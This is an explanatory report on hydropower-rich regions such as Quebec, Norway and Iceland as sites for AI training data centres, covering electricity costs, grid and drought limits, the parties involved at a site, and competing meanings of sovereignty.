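# Hydropower-rich regions as hosts for frontier AI computing, and the sovereignty questions they raise

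## Hydropower, frontier AI computing and the meanings of sovereignty

Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. One cluster can draw as much electricity as a city, so these companies look for places with plenty of power to sell. Regions with big rivers and dams, such as Quebec, Norway and Iceland, have become candidates. Fafo, a Norwegian research foundation, lists political stability, renewable hydropower, good fibre-optic links, ample land and a cold climate among Norway's attractions, and treats cheap electricity as the decisive one.

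Public bodies own most of the dams, but many of the companies that come for the electricity are foreign, and most of the chips are American designs. Decisions about who gets the electricity used to concern mainly smelters and paper mills, but now they also affect who controls a technology that governments regard as strategic. People debate this as a question of sovereignty, a word with several meanings.

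### Capacity, energy and water

It is easy to misread a story about data centres by confusing capacity with energy. Capacity is the rate at which a plant can supply power or a site can use it, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount supplied or used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh) or, for whole countries, terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a million MWh. A site that draws 1,000 MW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760,000 MWh, or 8.76 TWh. A real site of that size would use somewhat less, since chips are sometimes idle and cooling needs vary with the weather.

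A figure in megawatts can also refer to announced, reserved, built or used capacity. At Støleheia in southern Norway, the data-centre company Bulk plans a campus of up to 1,000 MW and has reserved 625 MW on the grid. Fafo found in the grid company's records that the site had a 19 MW connection in June 2026. That is the most the site may draw, and its actual use could be lower.

Hydropower plants come in two main kinds. A reservoir plant stores water behind a dam and releases it through the turbines when its owner wants power. A run-of-river plant has little storage, so it generates with whatever flow the river brings. Quebec has both. Robert-Bourassa, the province's largest power station at 5,616 MW, draws on a vast northern reservoir. Beauharnois, near Montreal, runs on the flow of the St Lawrence, with little storage.

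Hydro-Québec, the province's public power company, calls its 28 major reservoirs "true natural batteries". *The state of energy in Quebec* (Pineau, 2026) reports that together they can hold up to 176 TWh, nearly as much as the province uses in a year. Unlike batteries, however, they can be refilled only by rain and snow. Hydro-Québec's hydroelectric stations have a capacity of 36,809 MW, which would yield about 322 TWh if they ran at full power all year. In 2025 the company's plants delivered 148.7 TWh to Quebec customers, and even with sales outside the province, the total was only about half of that maximum. Less water than normal has flowed into the reservoirs since 2023, and sales outside Quebec fell from 35.6 TWh in 2022 to 11.8 TWh in 2025 (Hydro-Québec, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

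Capacity can run short as well. Quebec heats its buildings largely with electricity, and demand reached 41,502 MW at 8 a.m. on 24 January 2026. Hydro-Québec's own plants in the province have an installed capacity of 37,369 MW, so it needed power from other producers. A hydropower system may thus lack capacity on a freezing morning even with full reservoirs, or lack energy after several dry years even with idle turbines. A data centre adds to both problems because it draws power day and night, all year.

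This is why the terms of supply matter. Firm power is electricity that the supplier must deliver at all times. Interruptible power is electricity that the supplier may cut under agreed conditions, usually in return for a lower price or a payment. Pineau describes how Hydro-Québec pays some customers to accept interruptions because this costs less than buying power on the short-term market. Norwegian grid companies have a related arrangement called conditional connection, which lets a customer connect to a crowded part of the grid if it accepts that the company may reduce or disconnect its supply to keep the system stable. Norwegian officials think this suits data centres well, because most already have batteries and diesel generators.

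### Why training can sit far from its users

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data. The chips run for weeks or months, and no user is waiting for a reply during that time. The data arrives and the finished model leaves by fibre-optic cable. When people later use the model, each request travels to a data centre and back, and they notice if the reply is slow.

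*The data centre industry*, the Norwegian government's 2025 strategy from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, bases part of its commercial case on this difference. It argues that Norway can compete for training because training can "in principle" happen anywhere in the world, whereas use more often has to happen near the user. It also estimates that roughly 10 per cent of the energy AI consumes goes to developing models, 30 per cent to training and 60 per cent to use. These shares come from a 2024 study by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, and practice has changed quickly since then. But if they are even roughly right, training, which can more easily be done far from users, is a smaller part of the market than use.

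The division between the two is less sharp than the ministry suggests. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a round trip between Paris and northern Norway takes a few hundredths of a second. A person waiting several seconds for a long written answer will not notice that delay, though voice conversations and the control of machines tolerate less delay. Much ordinary use could also run in the north, if the cables are good and the law allows the data to be sent there.

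Training is difficult when the chips are far apart, because thousands of them must constantly exchange results, which is far easier inside one building or campus. A developer planning a big training run therefore wants hundreds of megawatts in one place, and a hydropower region with ten scattered 20 MW sites is less useful than one with 200 MW at a single site. Interruptions do less harm to training than to most industrial processes, because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last saved copy. The main cost of a pause is that expensive chips sit idle.

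### The parties at a site

Calling a site "Google's data centre" or "a Norwegian data centre" may be accurate but leave out most of the companies involved. Fafo divides a data centre into five layers, from bottom to top: land and power; the building; the internal power supply, fibre and cooling; the servers and chips; and the services that reach users. Different companies may supply each layer, or one company may own them all. The parties listed below are these suppliers, plus the chip maker and the government.

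| Party | What it brings to the site | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The models, the demand for computing and often the money | Its custom, when a contract ends |
| Operator | The running of the data centre, for itself or for tenants | Access to the halls and to technical staff |
| Building owner | The halls and often the land (frequently the same company as the operator) | The lease |
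| Chip maker | The specialised processors | New chips, spare parts and software updates |
| Power producer | The energy, often under a power purchase agreement, a contract for a fixed period on set terms | Energy beyond the contract |
| Grid company | The connection and the transmission of power | A place on the grid |
| Government | Permits, tax rules, security rules and sometimes the power company itself | Permission to build or expand |

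Google is both customer and operator at Skien, south-west of Oslo, through its subsidiary WS Computing, with 120 MW connected in June 2026. At Hamar, the Norwegian operator Green Mountain runs a site for TikTok with a 110 MW connection. The British AI computing company Nscale is one of the companies behind a site at Kvandal, near Narvik in the far north, with 5 MW connected and 230 MW reserved. Microsoft serves Norwegian customers partly from data halls that belong to other companies. If the Norwegian government gave an order about the machines, the company that had to obey would be different in each case.

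The chip maker usually has the weakest ties of any party to the host jurisdiction, the state or province where the data centre stands, and may have no staff or property there. Yet its home government can stop a delivery through export controls, which restrict the foreign sale or use of goods such as advanced AI chips. A host with abundant hydropower may therefore still depend on a decision in Washington to get the chips.

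### Quebec, Norway and Iceland

Quebec generated 195.5 TWh of electricity in 2023, 94 per cent of it from hydropower, according to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Renewable Energy in Canada*. Statistics Canada's *Electricity supply and disposition, 2024 (preliminary)* (2025) reports that the province's hydroelectric output in 2024 was 172.5 TWh, half the Canadian total. The dominant producer is Hydro-Québec, which the provincial government wholly owns. The company has a monopoly on hydroelectric projects above 50 MW, except where the province has assigned the rights to an industrial company, such as the aluminium producer Rio Tinto. It also runs the transmission grid and nearly all local distribution, so a data-centre company usually deals with Hydro-Québec for both its power and its grid connection.

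Quebec does not generate all the electricity it uses. Hydro-Québec (2026) put 198.8 TWh into its main grid in 2025, 89.5 per cent of it hydropower, but bought 31.2 TWh of that total outside the province. A large part of the purchased electricity comes from Churchill Falls, a 5,428 MW station in neighbouring Labrador whose output Quebec takes under a 1969 contract that runs until 2041. In 2024 the parties reached a non-binding agreement to replace the contract with one lasting until 2075.

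Norway generated a record 161.8 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *Lowest electricity price since 2020*. Hydropower supplied about 90 per cent, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norway Sets Record for Electricity Production and Exports, Helped by Warm 2025* (2026), and wind most of the rest. The largest producer, the state-owned company Statkraft, generated 51.2 TWh of hydropower in Norway that year, according to Water Power Magazine's *Statkraft posts record generation on back of strong hydropower output*. That is a little under a third of the national total. Many municipal and county companies own other plants, and a separate state company, Statnett, runs the national grid.

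Power supply and prices vary widely within Norway. In 2025, output rose by 23 per cent in central and northern Norway, while hydropower production in the south fell by 3 per cent. Transmission capacity between north and south is limited, and the wholesale price in the south-west was more than seven times the price in the north. An AI developer would therefore face quite different power markets in Narvik and Kristiansand, although both are in the same country.

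Iceland is much smaller, and gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from geothermal plants and nearly all the rest from hydropower. It uses about 20 TWh a year, according to a chart in Islandsbanki's *Iceland* (2026), and generates about the same amount because no cable links it to another country's grid. The state-owned company Landsvirkjun produces more than 70 per cent of the country's electricity from 14 hydropower and three geothermal stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. HS Orka, a smaller producer, operates the Svartsengi geothermal plant on the volcanically active Reykjanes Peninsula. Three companies own the country's seven data centres.

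The 1,000 MW site from the earlier example would use about 4 per cent of the electricity that Hydro-Québec fed into its main grid in 2025, or about 5 per cent of Norway's electricity output. Its demand would equal more than two-fifths of Iceland's current electricity use.

Other regions with the same mixture of rivers, dams and heavy industry include British Columbia and Manitoba in Canada, northern Sweden, the Columbia River basin in the United States, Paraguay and New Zealand. New Zealand's largest single user of electricity is an aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point, according to MBIE, the ministry in charge of energy.

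### From smelters to data centres

Making aluminium means passing a strong electric current through molten material, and each tonne takes roughly 14 MWh. Before long-distance transmission was cheap, power from a remote waterfall had few other buyers, so companies built smelters in these places, shipping the ore in and the metal out. Quebec's industrial dams and Iceland's first large hydropower station, at Búrfell, were developed together with smelters.

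Icelandic governments took this approach furthest. The 690 MW Kárahnjúkar plant, completed in the late 2000s, serves a single aluminium smelter on the east coast. By 2013 the aluminium industry used up to 70 per cent of the country's electricity, according to the Wikipedia article *Electricity sector in Iceland*. Landsvirkjun ties some of its power contracts to the price of aluminium, so its revenue tends to rise and fall with that price. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue from energy sales was 19 per cent higher than a year earlier, which Landsvirkjun's *Higher revenue and solid performance in the second quarter* (2026) attributes mainly to higher aluminium prices. Relying on a few smelters also exposes the company to their breakdowns. Landsvirkjun's *Solid operations and increased revenues from electricity sales* records one in October 2025 that stopped two-thirds of the production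 cells at the Norðurál smelter.

Data centres followed aluminium smelters almost directly on the Columbia River. The US government began building the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams in the 1930s. Alcoa opened a smelter at Vancouver, Washington, in 1940, and wartime demand for aircraft brought more. When power prices in the western states jumped in 2000 and 2001, most of the region's smelters stopped production, and few recovered. Google opened a data centre at The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006, and later bought a former smelter site in the town. Microsoft built data centres upstream at Quincy, Washington.

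In Norway and Iceland, cryptocurrency miners, who need little besides cheap power, often used the electricity before AI data centres did. Nscale's 30 MW connection in the industrial park at Glomfjord, on the coast of northern Norway, previously served the mining company Kryptovault. Governments have been glad to see the miners go. The Norwegian ministry presents data centres as a way to use the country's power at home instead of selling it abroad, and Islandsbanki's economists describe the data centre business as "exporting electricity via fibre optic cable".

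Aluminium smelters and data centres both need a large, steady supply of electricity, and both sell mainly to customers elsewhere. But a smelter's cells freeze solid if the power fails for more than a few hours. Its furnaces can also work for decades, whereas AI chips lose their commercial value within years. Unlike aluminium, a data centre's output may include other people's private records, or a model that several governments would like to control.

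### Three meanings of sovereignty

The oldest of the three meanings is legal authority over territory, the right to make and enforce rules in a place. For example, under a Norwegian regulation in force since January 2025, the national communications authority may order data-centre operators in a crisis to run their services with staff and technical solutions located in Norway. The order applies to foreign and Norwegian operators alike, because the data centres are in Norway. Its effect would depend on which engineers, spare parts and software the operator can reach from inside the country.

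A federation divides this authority. According to Electricity Canada's *Electricity 101* (2026), Canadian provinces govern electricity generation and transmission within their borders, while the federal government governs trade between provinces and with other countries. Quebec can therefore decide whether a data centre gets power, although it is not a sovereign state.

People also use "sovereignty" to mean control of a resource or a technology. In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have "permanent sovereignty" over their natural resources, and politicians now speak in similar terms about data and chips. Compute sovereignty in this sense is a state's ability to decide who uses the computing capacity it depends on, and how. A state can lack this ability even when the machines are on its territory. Norway can inspect and tax Google's buildings at Skien,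 but Google decides what its chips are used for. A group that includes the telecoms company Telenor and the power company Hafslund is building data centres around Oslo under the name Skygard. It advertises Norwegian ownership and operation because some customers want these as well as a Norwegian location, but it still has to buy its chips from abroad.

Sovereignty can also mean political independence, the freedom of a people to govern itself without another state dictating its choices. A country may have full legal authority over a data centre and still give way when a stronger neighbour threatens its trade or security. In Quebec, "sovereignty" has been the ordinary name for independence from Canada since the late 1960s, and voters rejected it in referendums in 1980 and 1995. A Quebec politician who promises to defend sovereignty in a debate about Hydro-Québec and foreign data centres may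 mean control of the dams, separation from Canada, or both.

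## What cheap hydropower is worth to an AI developer

A host jurisdiction's leverage over an AI developer depends partly on how much the developer would lose by going elsewhere. Norway has dams at both ends of the country, but its wholesale electricity can cost anywhere from a quarter of the German price to slightly more than it. Power lines, contracts and regulation explain most of that range.

### Why electricity near a dam can be cheap

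A dam costs a lot to build, but it lasts for generations and costs little to run because the water is free. Quebec comes closest to passing this low cost on to its customers. *Factum of 9380-8566 Québec Inc. and Google Cloud Canada Corporation* (Cain, 2026) describes a "heritage pool" of 165 TWh a year from twentieth-century hydroelectric plants. In 2021 this power cost 3.08 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh, a thousandth of an MWh), while newer supplies cost about 11 cents. Cain wrote the document for Google, which opposes a higher rate for data centres, but took both figures from Hydro-Québec's publications. Quebec's industrial rates are low because they average a lot of old, cheap power with a little new, expensive power, and each large new customer increases the amount of expensive power needed.

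Norway sells its power through a market, where low running costs don't guarantee a low price. Producers compare today's price with what they might earn by saving the water for later. NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen andre kvartal 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Norwegian energy directorate, reports that in April 2026 sun and wind had made power cheap in continental Europe, so Norwegian producers cut their output and saved water for when prices would be higher. Where cables link the reservoirs to other countries, the local price therefore moves towards the foreign one. In the second quarter of 2026, wholesale power averaged 106 øre per kWh in south-western Norway and 104 in Germany (10 øre are worth about 1 US cent). In France, which relies mainly on nuclear plants, it averaged 58.

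Power in northern Norway, one of the country's five price areas, averaged 27 øre in the same quarter, the lowest price in Europe. The limited lines to the south and unusually full reservoirs held the price down. The region's hydropower also competes with wind farms and dams in northern Sweden for room on the grid. Strong wind in Sweden leaves little room, and the northern Norwegian price then falls so low that producers have reason to hold their water back. In one week of August 2026, power cost 12 øre in the north and 145 in the south-west, according to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen veke 35* (2026).

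A new power line can erase this kind of discount. Central Norway also had cheap power, averaging 14 øre in the second quarter of 2025, but a year later the average was 81 øre. A new line opened between Aurland and Sogndal in October 2025, which let more power flow between central and southern Norway. Low reservoirs contributed to the increase, but NVE lists the added capacity as one of the causes.

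The northern price has also been volatile. It was 5 øre in the second quarter of 2025, 65 in the first quarter of 2026 and 27 in the next. A site that drew 100 MW all year would pay 43 million kroner at the lowest of these prices and 572 million at the highest. Data centres that move north for the surplus will reduce it. The area's net exports were 1.6 TWh in the second quarter of 2026, and one 1,000 MW site would need 2.2 TWh in a quarter.

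Long contracts protect a buyer from such swings. Norway's power-intensive industries paid an average of 42 øre in 2025, before grid charges and taxes, while service companies paid 62.5. Statistics Norway attributes the low industrial price largely to fixed-price contracts that companies signed when power was cheaper. A producer offering a newcomer a contract now will instead consider the prices it expects over the coming years, including the effect of planned power lines.

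Landsvirkjun (2025) reports that transmission limits within Iceland leave the north with more electricity than the south, and presents this as an opening for long-term contracts in the north. Its example is a five-year contract to supply the data-centre operator atNorth in Akureyri with up to 12 MW of firm power from the second half of 2026, about an eighth of what a 100 MW site would need.

In Quebec, the government and a regulator decide what large customers pay. Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) proposes an average of 13 Canadian cents per kWh for large data centres, roughly double what large industrial customers pay. The regulator was still holding hearings on the proposal in late 2026.

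### The electricity bill of a 100 MW site

A 100 MW site in full use consumes 876,000 MWh a year. At 13 cents per kWh, the electricity costs about C$114 million. A rate of 6.5 cents halves that, saving about C$57 million a year.

Chips and buildings cost far more than electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing and power, has modelled a typical American data centre with 1,000 MW of computing equipment. It puts the total cost at US$8.5 million per MW each year, including electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes, and the purchase price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives, with a return on the capital. Epoch AI assumes that power costs 8.34 US cents per kWh, that the equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to the electricity it uses. On these assumptions, electricity costs about US$0.6 million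 per MW each year, or 7 per cent of the total. Most of the remaining US$7.9 million pays for equipment whose price hardly depends on its location.

In the 100 MW example, cooling and overheads would take about 12 MW and leave 88 MW for computing. Everything except electricity would then cost about US$690 million a year, or C$960 million at C$1.39 to the US dollar. Electricity would bring the total to C$1,017 million at the lower rate and C$1,074 million at the higher one. Doubling the price of power would raise the site's yearly cost by less than 6 per cent.

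The table compares results under different assumptions. The cases with three-year and seven-year chip lifetimes use Epoch AI's estimates for those lifetimes, and the last row is hypothetical.

| Case | Yearly costs other than electricity | Electricity at the lower price | Electricity at the higher price | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec at 6.5 or 13 cents | C$960m | C$57m | C$114m | 6% |
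| Same, but chips last three years | C$1,510m | C$57m | C$114m | 4% |
| Same, but chips last seven years | C$780m | C$57m | C$114m | 7% |
| Northern Norway or Germany, wholesale prices of spring 2026 | C$960m | C$33m | C$127m | 9% |
| Quebec, with all other costs at a tenth | C$96m | C$57m | C$114m | 37% |

Fafo regards cheap electricity as Norway's decisive attraction. The last row suggests that this was truer for cryptocurrency miners, whose machines cost little relative to the power they used, than it is for companies installing the newest AI chips. Those chips may also become more expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn that a 1,000 MW site with Nvidia's next generation of chips would need 3,557 racks at about US$9.1 million each. If owners wrote these off at the rate Epoch AI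 uses, the racks alone would cost US$7.8 billion a year, almost as much as Epoch AI's total for a whole site of that size. The estimate is at the high end and was reported by a minor technology site, but more expensive chips would further reduce electricity's share of costs.

The result also holds at higher power prices. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that a 1,000 MW site would pay US$1.3 billion a year for power at 15 US cents per kWh. That price is well above Quebec's proposed rate, yet the bill would be only about a seventh of the site's yearly cost. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reaches a consistent conclusion. It finds that American data centres deliver more computing for the money than Chinese ones, though the United States is usually thought to have better chips but more expensive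 electricity.

Price is still decisive in some cases. An operator that rents out computing and has revenue 10% above its costs would make about C$100 million a year from the 100 MW site at the lower rate. If it could not raise its rents, the higher rate would cut that profit by more than half. An AI developer with large profits, or with investors who tolerate losses, can absorb the same bill. Price also matters more as chips age. A company will keep running chips it has already paid for as long as the work earns more than the electricity and upkeep cost, which can be years longer where power is cheap. And if two sites are equally good in other respects, a difference of C$57 million a year can decide between them.

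Quebec's proposed rate of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour would mostly remove the province from that competition. It equals about 9.4 US cents, which is above the American average in Epoch AI's model. Quebec's existing industrial rates are roughly half the proposed rate and well below that average.

### What earlier power is worth

A late grid connection can cost more than expensive electricity. If the chips for the 100 MW site arrive before the connection is ready, the owner still bears most of the C$960 million in yearly costs, or up to C$80 million a month. One month of waiting would cost more than the cheaper rate saves in a year.

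A careful company would order the chips later and lose only the profit it would have made. If it could sell computing for 30 per cent above cost, a month's delay would cost it about C$25 million, and a year's delay would cancel more than five years of savings from cheap power. That margin is an assumption. At 10 per cent, a year's delay would cancel less than two years of savings, and a company that starts later can also buy better chips. But the calculation leaves out the value of having a new model ready before rivals do, which AI developers care about a great deal.

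The largest sites are growing so fast that a delay of several months can leave a new one well behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site planned to match the record when it opens would have only half the record capacity if it opened seven months late.

Developers' contracts suggest that they will accept costs beyond an ordinary electricity bill to get a large connection. Hydro-Québec's *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026) cites Google's agreement with the utility Entergy over a planned 500 MW data centre in Arkansas. In return for the power, Google agreed to help pay for a solar park and batteries, and to fund an energy-efficiency programme for households. Hydro-Québec has an interest in showing that data centres can afford more, and the agreement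 doesn't show what Google would have paid for an earlier connection.

### Cooling, carbon, stability and cables

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, a promotional announcement from 2025, attributes the choice of Narvik to its "abundant hydropower, low-cost energy, cool climate, and mature industrial base". It does not rank these advantages or put a monetary value on any of them.

The climate is the easiest of these to price. If cold air halved the overheads in Epoch AI's model, the same chips would need about 6 per cent less electricity. That would save the 100 MW site C$3 million to C$7 million a year, under 1 per cent of its total cost. The saving matters more where the grid connection limits the site's power, because the site could run nearly 6 MW more computing equipment on the same 100 MW. A cold climate helps less with liquid cooling, which OpenAI expects the Narvik site to use,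 because liquid carries heat away well even when fairly warm.

Low-carbon electricity has a market value, but the host does not keep all of it. Hydro-Québec cites the value of green electricity to data centres as one reason for its proposed rate. Landsvirkjun's contract with atNorth includes guarantees of origin, certificates that each represent one MWh of renewable generation. In Europe, producers can sell these certificates separately from the power, so a company in Frankfurt can buy Nordic certificates without moving its servers. Developers that want a physical supply of clean, steady power also have alternatives to hydropower. The Régie de l'énergie's *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026), the Quebec regulator's register of documents on the proposed rate, includes an October 2026 announcement by Google and the power company Constellation of a deal to bring 890 MW of new nuclear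 capacity to an American grid.

Political stability is harder to price, because it protects against events that may not happen. A data centre's buildings can stand for decades, and an owner who expects the rules to change, or a war to start nearby, will want a higher return. Norway, Iceland and Quebec have a low risk of war, but stable democracies change their prices too. Quebec plans to double the rate, although existing customers would get a five-year transition.

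A region needs enough network fibre, by more than one route, but extra cables beyond that add little for training. Iceland has the weakest network links of the three because all its traffic abroad goes through a few submarine cables.

### Hydropower against American gas and the Gulf

The United States competes mainly on speed and size. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, companies plan their largest sites in states such as Texas because plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation make it easier to bring thousands of megawatts to one place. A developer can put gas turbines beside the data centre and start running it before the grid company has finished its lines. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did this in and around Memphis. Quartz (2026) reported in May a projection that xAI's Colossus 2 site there would reach 1,000 MW within 12 months of the start of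 construction. By September, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the site as the largest in operation, with an estimated 946 MW of computing equipment.

Sites powered by gas do not always open so quickly. The local utility is building new gas plants for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, but Epoch AI forecasts, based on construction progress and permit documents, that the first phase will probably not open until January 2028.

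The price of such power depends on the cost of fuel and turbines. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per MWh, so with gas at US$4 per million BTU, fuel costs 2.8 US cents per kWh. If the plant costs US$2,500 per kW, runs continuously, and the owner recovers a tenth of its cost each year, that adds 2.9 cents. Maintenance brings the total to a little over 6 US cents, or about 8.5 Canadian cents. These are round figures, and spare turbines for breakdowns would raise them. At this price, gas power costs more than Quebec's existing industrial rate but less than the proposed one. By the earlier calculation, choosing gas over the existing rate would add about 2 per cent to the yearly cost of a site, which a developer would recover by starting operation a few weeks or months earlier.

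The best-known project in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, a 1,000 MW cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Gulf governments control land, fuel and power companies, and can assign all of them to one project. They can also offer cheap electricity, but even free power would save the 100 MW site only C$57 million a year compared with Quebec's existing rate, or less than 6 per cent of its total cost.

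But the Gulf's heat makes cooling harder, American chips need US export licences, and the region is less secure. NVE records that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, gas prices rose to their highest level since the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. Higher gas prices also pushed up power prices in southern Norway, but a data centre in Abu Dhabi is also close to the fighting.

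Hydropower regions have a cleaner power supply than the United States or the Gulf, and in some places, such as northern Norway in a wet year, the power is also cheaper. Their projects are much smaller, though, and can be slow. OpenAI announced a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik by the end of 2026, but in June 2026 the site still had only its 5 MW connection. A developer in a hurry benefits from low prices in Narvik or Quebec only if the power arrives about as soon as it would in Texas.

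## How much power hydropower regions can spare

Norway generated 161 TWh of electricity in 2025 and used 138 TWh, according to NVE's *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026). It exported the other 23 TWh, enough to run two 1,000 MW data centres all year. Yet in April 2026 the state grid company, Statnett, stopped reserving capacity for large new industrial users in much of northern Norway. In November it paused new reservations for data centres nationwide until August 2027 at the latest, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). A region with a large yearly surplus can still be unable to supply a large new customer if it lacks enough water in dry years, enough generating capacity on the coldest mornings, or spare capacity on its power lines.

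### Dry years

A data centre on firm power needs as much electricity in a dry year as in a wet one, so a record surplus is a poor guide to how much power a region can commit. NVE estimates that Norway's surplus in a year of normal weather is about 15 TWh, a third less than in 2025. Hydropower plants generated about 144 TWh in 2025, but the usable inflow was worth only 138 TWh, so some of the output came from stored water. Southern reservoirs also received less water than usual, while those in central and northern Norway were so full that producers let some water run past the turbines.

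NVE expects Norway's normal surplus to shrink to 4 TWh by 2030, with consumption rising to 157 TWh and output to only 161 TWh. Since 2022 Norway has added about 0.6 TWh of new generation a year. A 100 MW data centre running at 70 per cent of capacity, the average NVE assumes, would use about a year's addition. Output should grow faster towards 2035, mainly from offshore wind, but NVE stresses that this depends on decisions made now.

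In Quebec, the drought has mainly affected exports, which Hydro-Québec cut by almost 24 TWh between 2022 and 2025 to keep water in its reservoirs. That is more than two 1,000 MW sites would use in a year. Hydro-Québec could cut this much because it had been selling much of the power on short-term markets, where it was free to stop, as it would not be with a data centre on a firm contract. If Quebec had promised 20 TWh of its 2022 exports to data centres, it would have been about 8 TWh short by 2025, when it had only about 12 TWh left to export, and would have had to buy the difference or draw its reservoirs down further. Exports are also becoming harder to cut, because in June 2026 Hydro-Québec began supplying part of the New York metropolitan area under a long-term contract.

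Iceland has no power cable to other countries, so it can't cut exports or import electricity during a shortage, and its industry has to use less. When reservoirs were low in the winter of 2021–22, Landsvirkjun reduced deliveries to aluminium smelters, data centres and fishmeal factories, and turned away new cryptocurrency miners. It cut industrial deliveries again in 2024. Fishmeal factories, which buy interruptible power, can burn oil instead. Data centres can switch to diesel generators, but only for as long as their owners will pay to run them.

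Norway's power links with other countries let it import about 9,000 MW, more than a third of its peak demand. Producers can therefore enter the winter with less water in their reservoirs than they used to. NVE says the links make energy shortages less likely, but warns that relying more on imports would leave Norway more exposed to weather and breakdowns abroad.

### Cold mornings

Norwegian electricity demand set a record on 7 January 2026, averaging 25,300 MW over one hour, while the country's plants produced about 27,000 MW. NVE assesses the margin in such hours by comparing the highest demand it expects with the lowest generating capacity likely to be available, since severe cold can reduce hydropower capacity and may coincide with light wind. On this cautious measure, Norway has about 2,600 MW to spare, forecast to fall to 1,200 MW by 2030. The forecast already allows for many new data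 centres, but an additional 1,000 MW site would take most of the remaining margin.

Margins vary far more between regions. In the tightest hour, south-eastern Norway, which includes Oslo, would be about 5,900 MW short without power from its neighbours, while western Norway would have 4,100 MW left over.

Quebec's peak demand in January 2026 exceeded the capacity of Hydro-Québec's plants in the province by more than 4,000 MW. Data centres have contributed little to this gap so far, with a combined peak of about 200 MW. If they reach the 1,000 MW that Hydro-Québec forecasts for 2035, they would account for about 2 per cent of a peak as large as January's.

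A data centre could avoid adding to the peak by switching off when demand is highest. A site that stopped for the 100 coldest hours of the year would lose only about 1 per cent of its running time. Because it would still use nearly as much energy over the year, switching off helps a region that lacks capacity much more than one that lacks energy. Operators may refuse, however. The energy news service Argus reports in *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026) that operators of cloud and AI data centres want electricity at all hours and hardly react to its price. Some large users do accept limits on their supply. At the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of the grid capacity that Norwegian customers of all kinds had reserved was for conditional connection.

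### Power in the wrong place

Northern Norway normally has a surplus of 9 TWh, but in April 2026 Statnett stopped reserving capacity for large industrial users north of the Svartisen glacier, an area that includes Narvik. Statnett's reason was that existing reservations and ordinary growth together created an unacceptable risk of running short of capacity.

A region can have both a surplus and a shortage in the same year. The surplus is a total for the year, and the lines south are too weak to carry all of it away. The shortage would occur in a few cold hours, when lines into and within the region might not deliver enough power where it is needed. Much of the generation is in Nordland, the region's southernmost county, hundreds of kilometres south of the Melkøya gas plant, which will add about 3 TWh of demand when it switches from its own gas turbines to the grid. NVE expects the northern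 surplus to halve by 2030. In a June letter to NVE, Statnett (2026) judged that stronger lines would help but not solve the problem alone, and that new power plants inside the region would be important.

Strengthening one line can also move the bottleneck elsewhere. Since the upgraded line between Aurland and Sogndal opened, the main bottleneck in that part of the grid has moved north, to the lines running south from Klæbu, near Trondheim. New lines also take a long time to build, and Statnett plans one between Lillehammer and Oslo for around 2040. A developer can avoid some of the wait by building beside the power stations, and NVE names north-western Hallingdal, a valley between Oslo and Bergen, as a place where the main grid has room for new demand. Nationally, NVE expects grid capacity to limit data centre growth more than power prices will.

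### What data centres use and what they have asked for

In 2025 the Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* listed 2,691 MW of grid capacity reserved for new data centres and another 4,390 MW in the queue. By November 2026 the reserved capacity had grown to 4,200 MW and the queue to 9,100 MW, according to Statnett figures reported by Evertiq. Statnett also had enquiries for a further 18,000 MW. Together with the 800 MW already connected, these come to 32,100 MW, well above Norway's record electricity demand for all uses.

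The table compares these figures with those for Quebec and Iceland. The last row assumes that the site runs at full power all year.

| | Quebec | Norway | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity output | 195.5 TWh (2023) | 161 TWh (2025) | About 20 TWh |
| Data centre use now | About 200 MW at peak | 3.3 TWh in 2025; 800 MW connected in November 2026 | About 70 MW |
| Capacity reserved or queued | A selection process for projects above 5 MW | 4,200 MW reserved; 9,100 MW queued | Recent contracts of 12 MW each |
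| Forecast | About 1,000 MW at peak by 2035 | About 8 TWh in 2030 | Landsvirkjun expects growth but gives no figure |
| One 1,000 MW site as a share of output | 4.5% | 5.4% | 44% |

Connected capacity is a poor measure of use. Norway's 3.3 TWh in 2025 corresponds to an average of about 380 MW, less than half of what its data centres could draw in November 2026. Some of that capacity was new, and operators rarely use all their capacity. At 70 per cent use, Quebec's forecast of 1,000 MW would come to about 6 TWh a year, somewhat less than Norway expects its data centres to use five years earlier. Hydro-Québec calls the growth from 200 MW to 1,000 MW "sevenfold", but it is fivefold.

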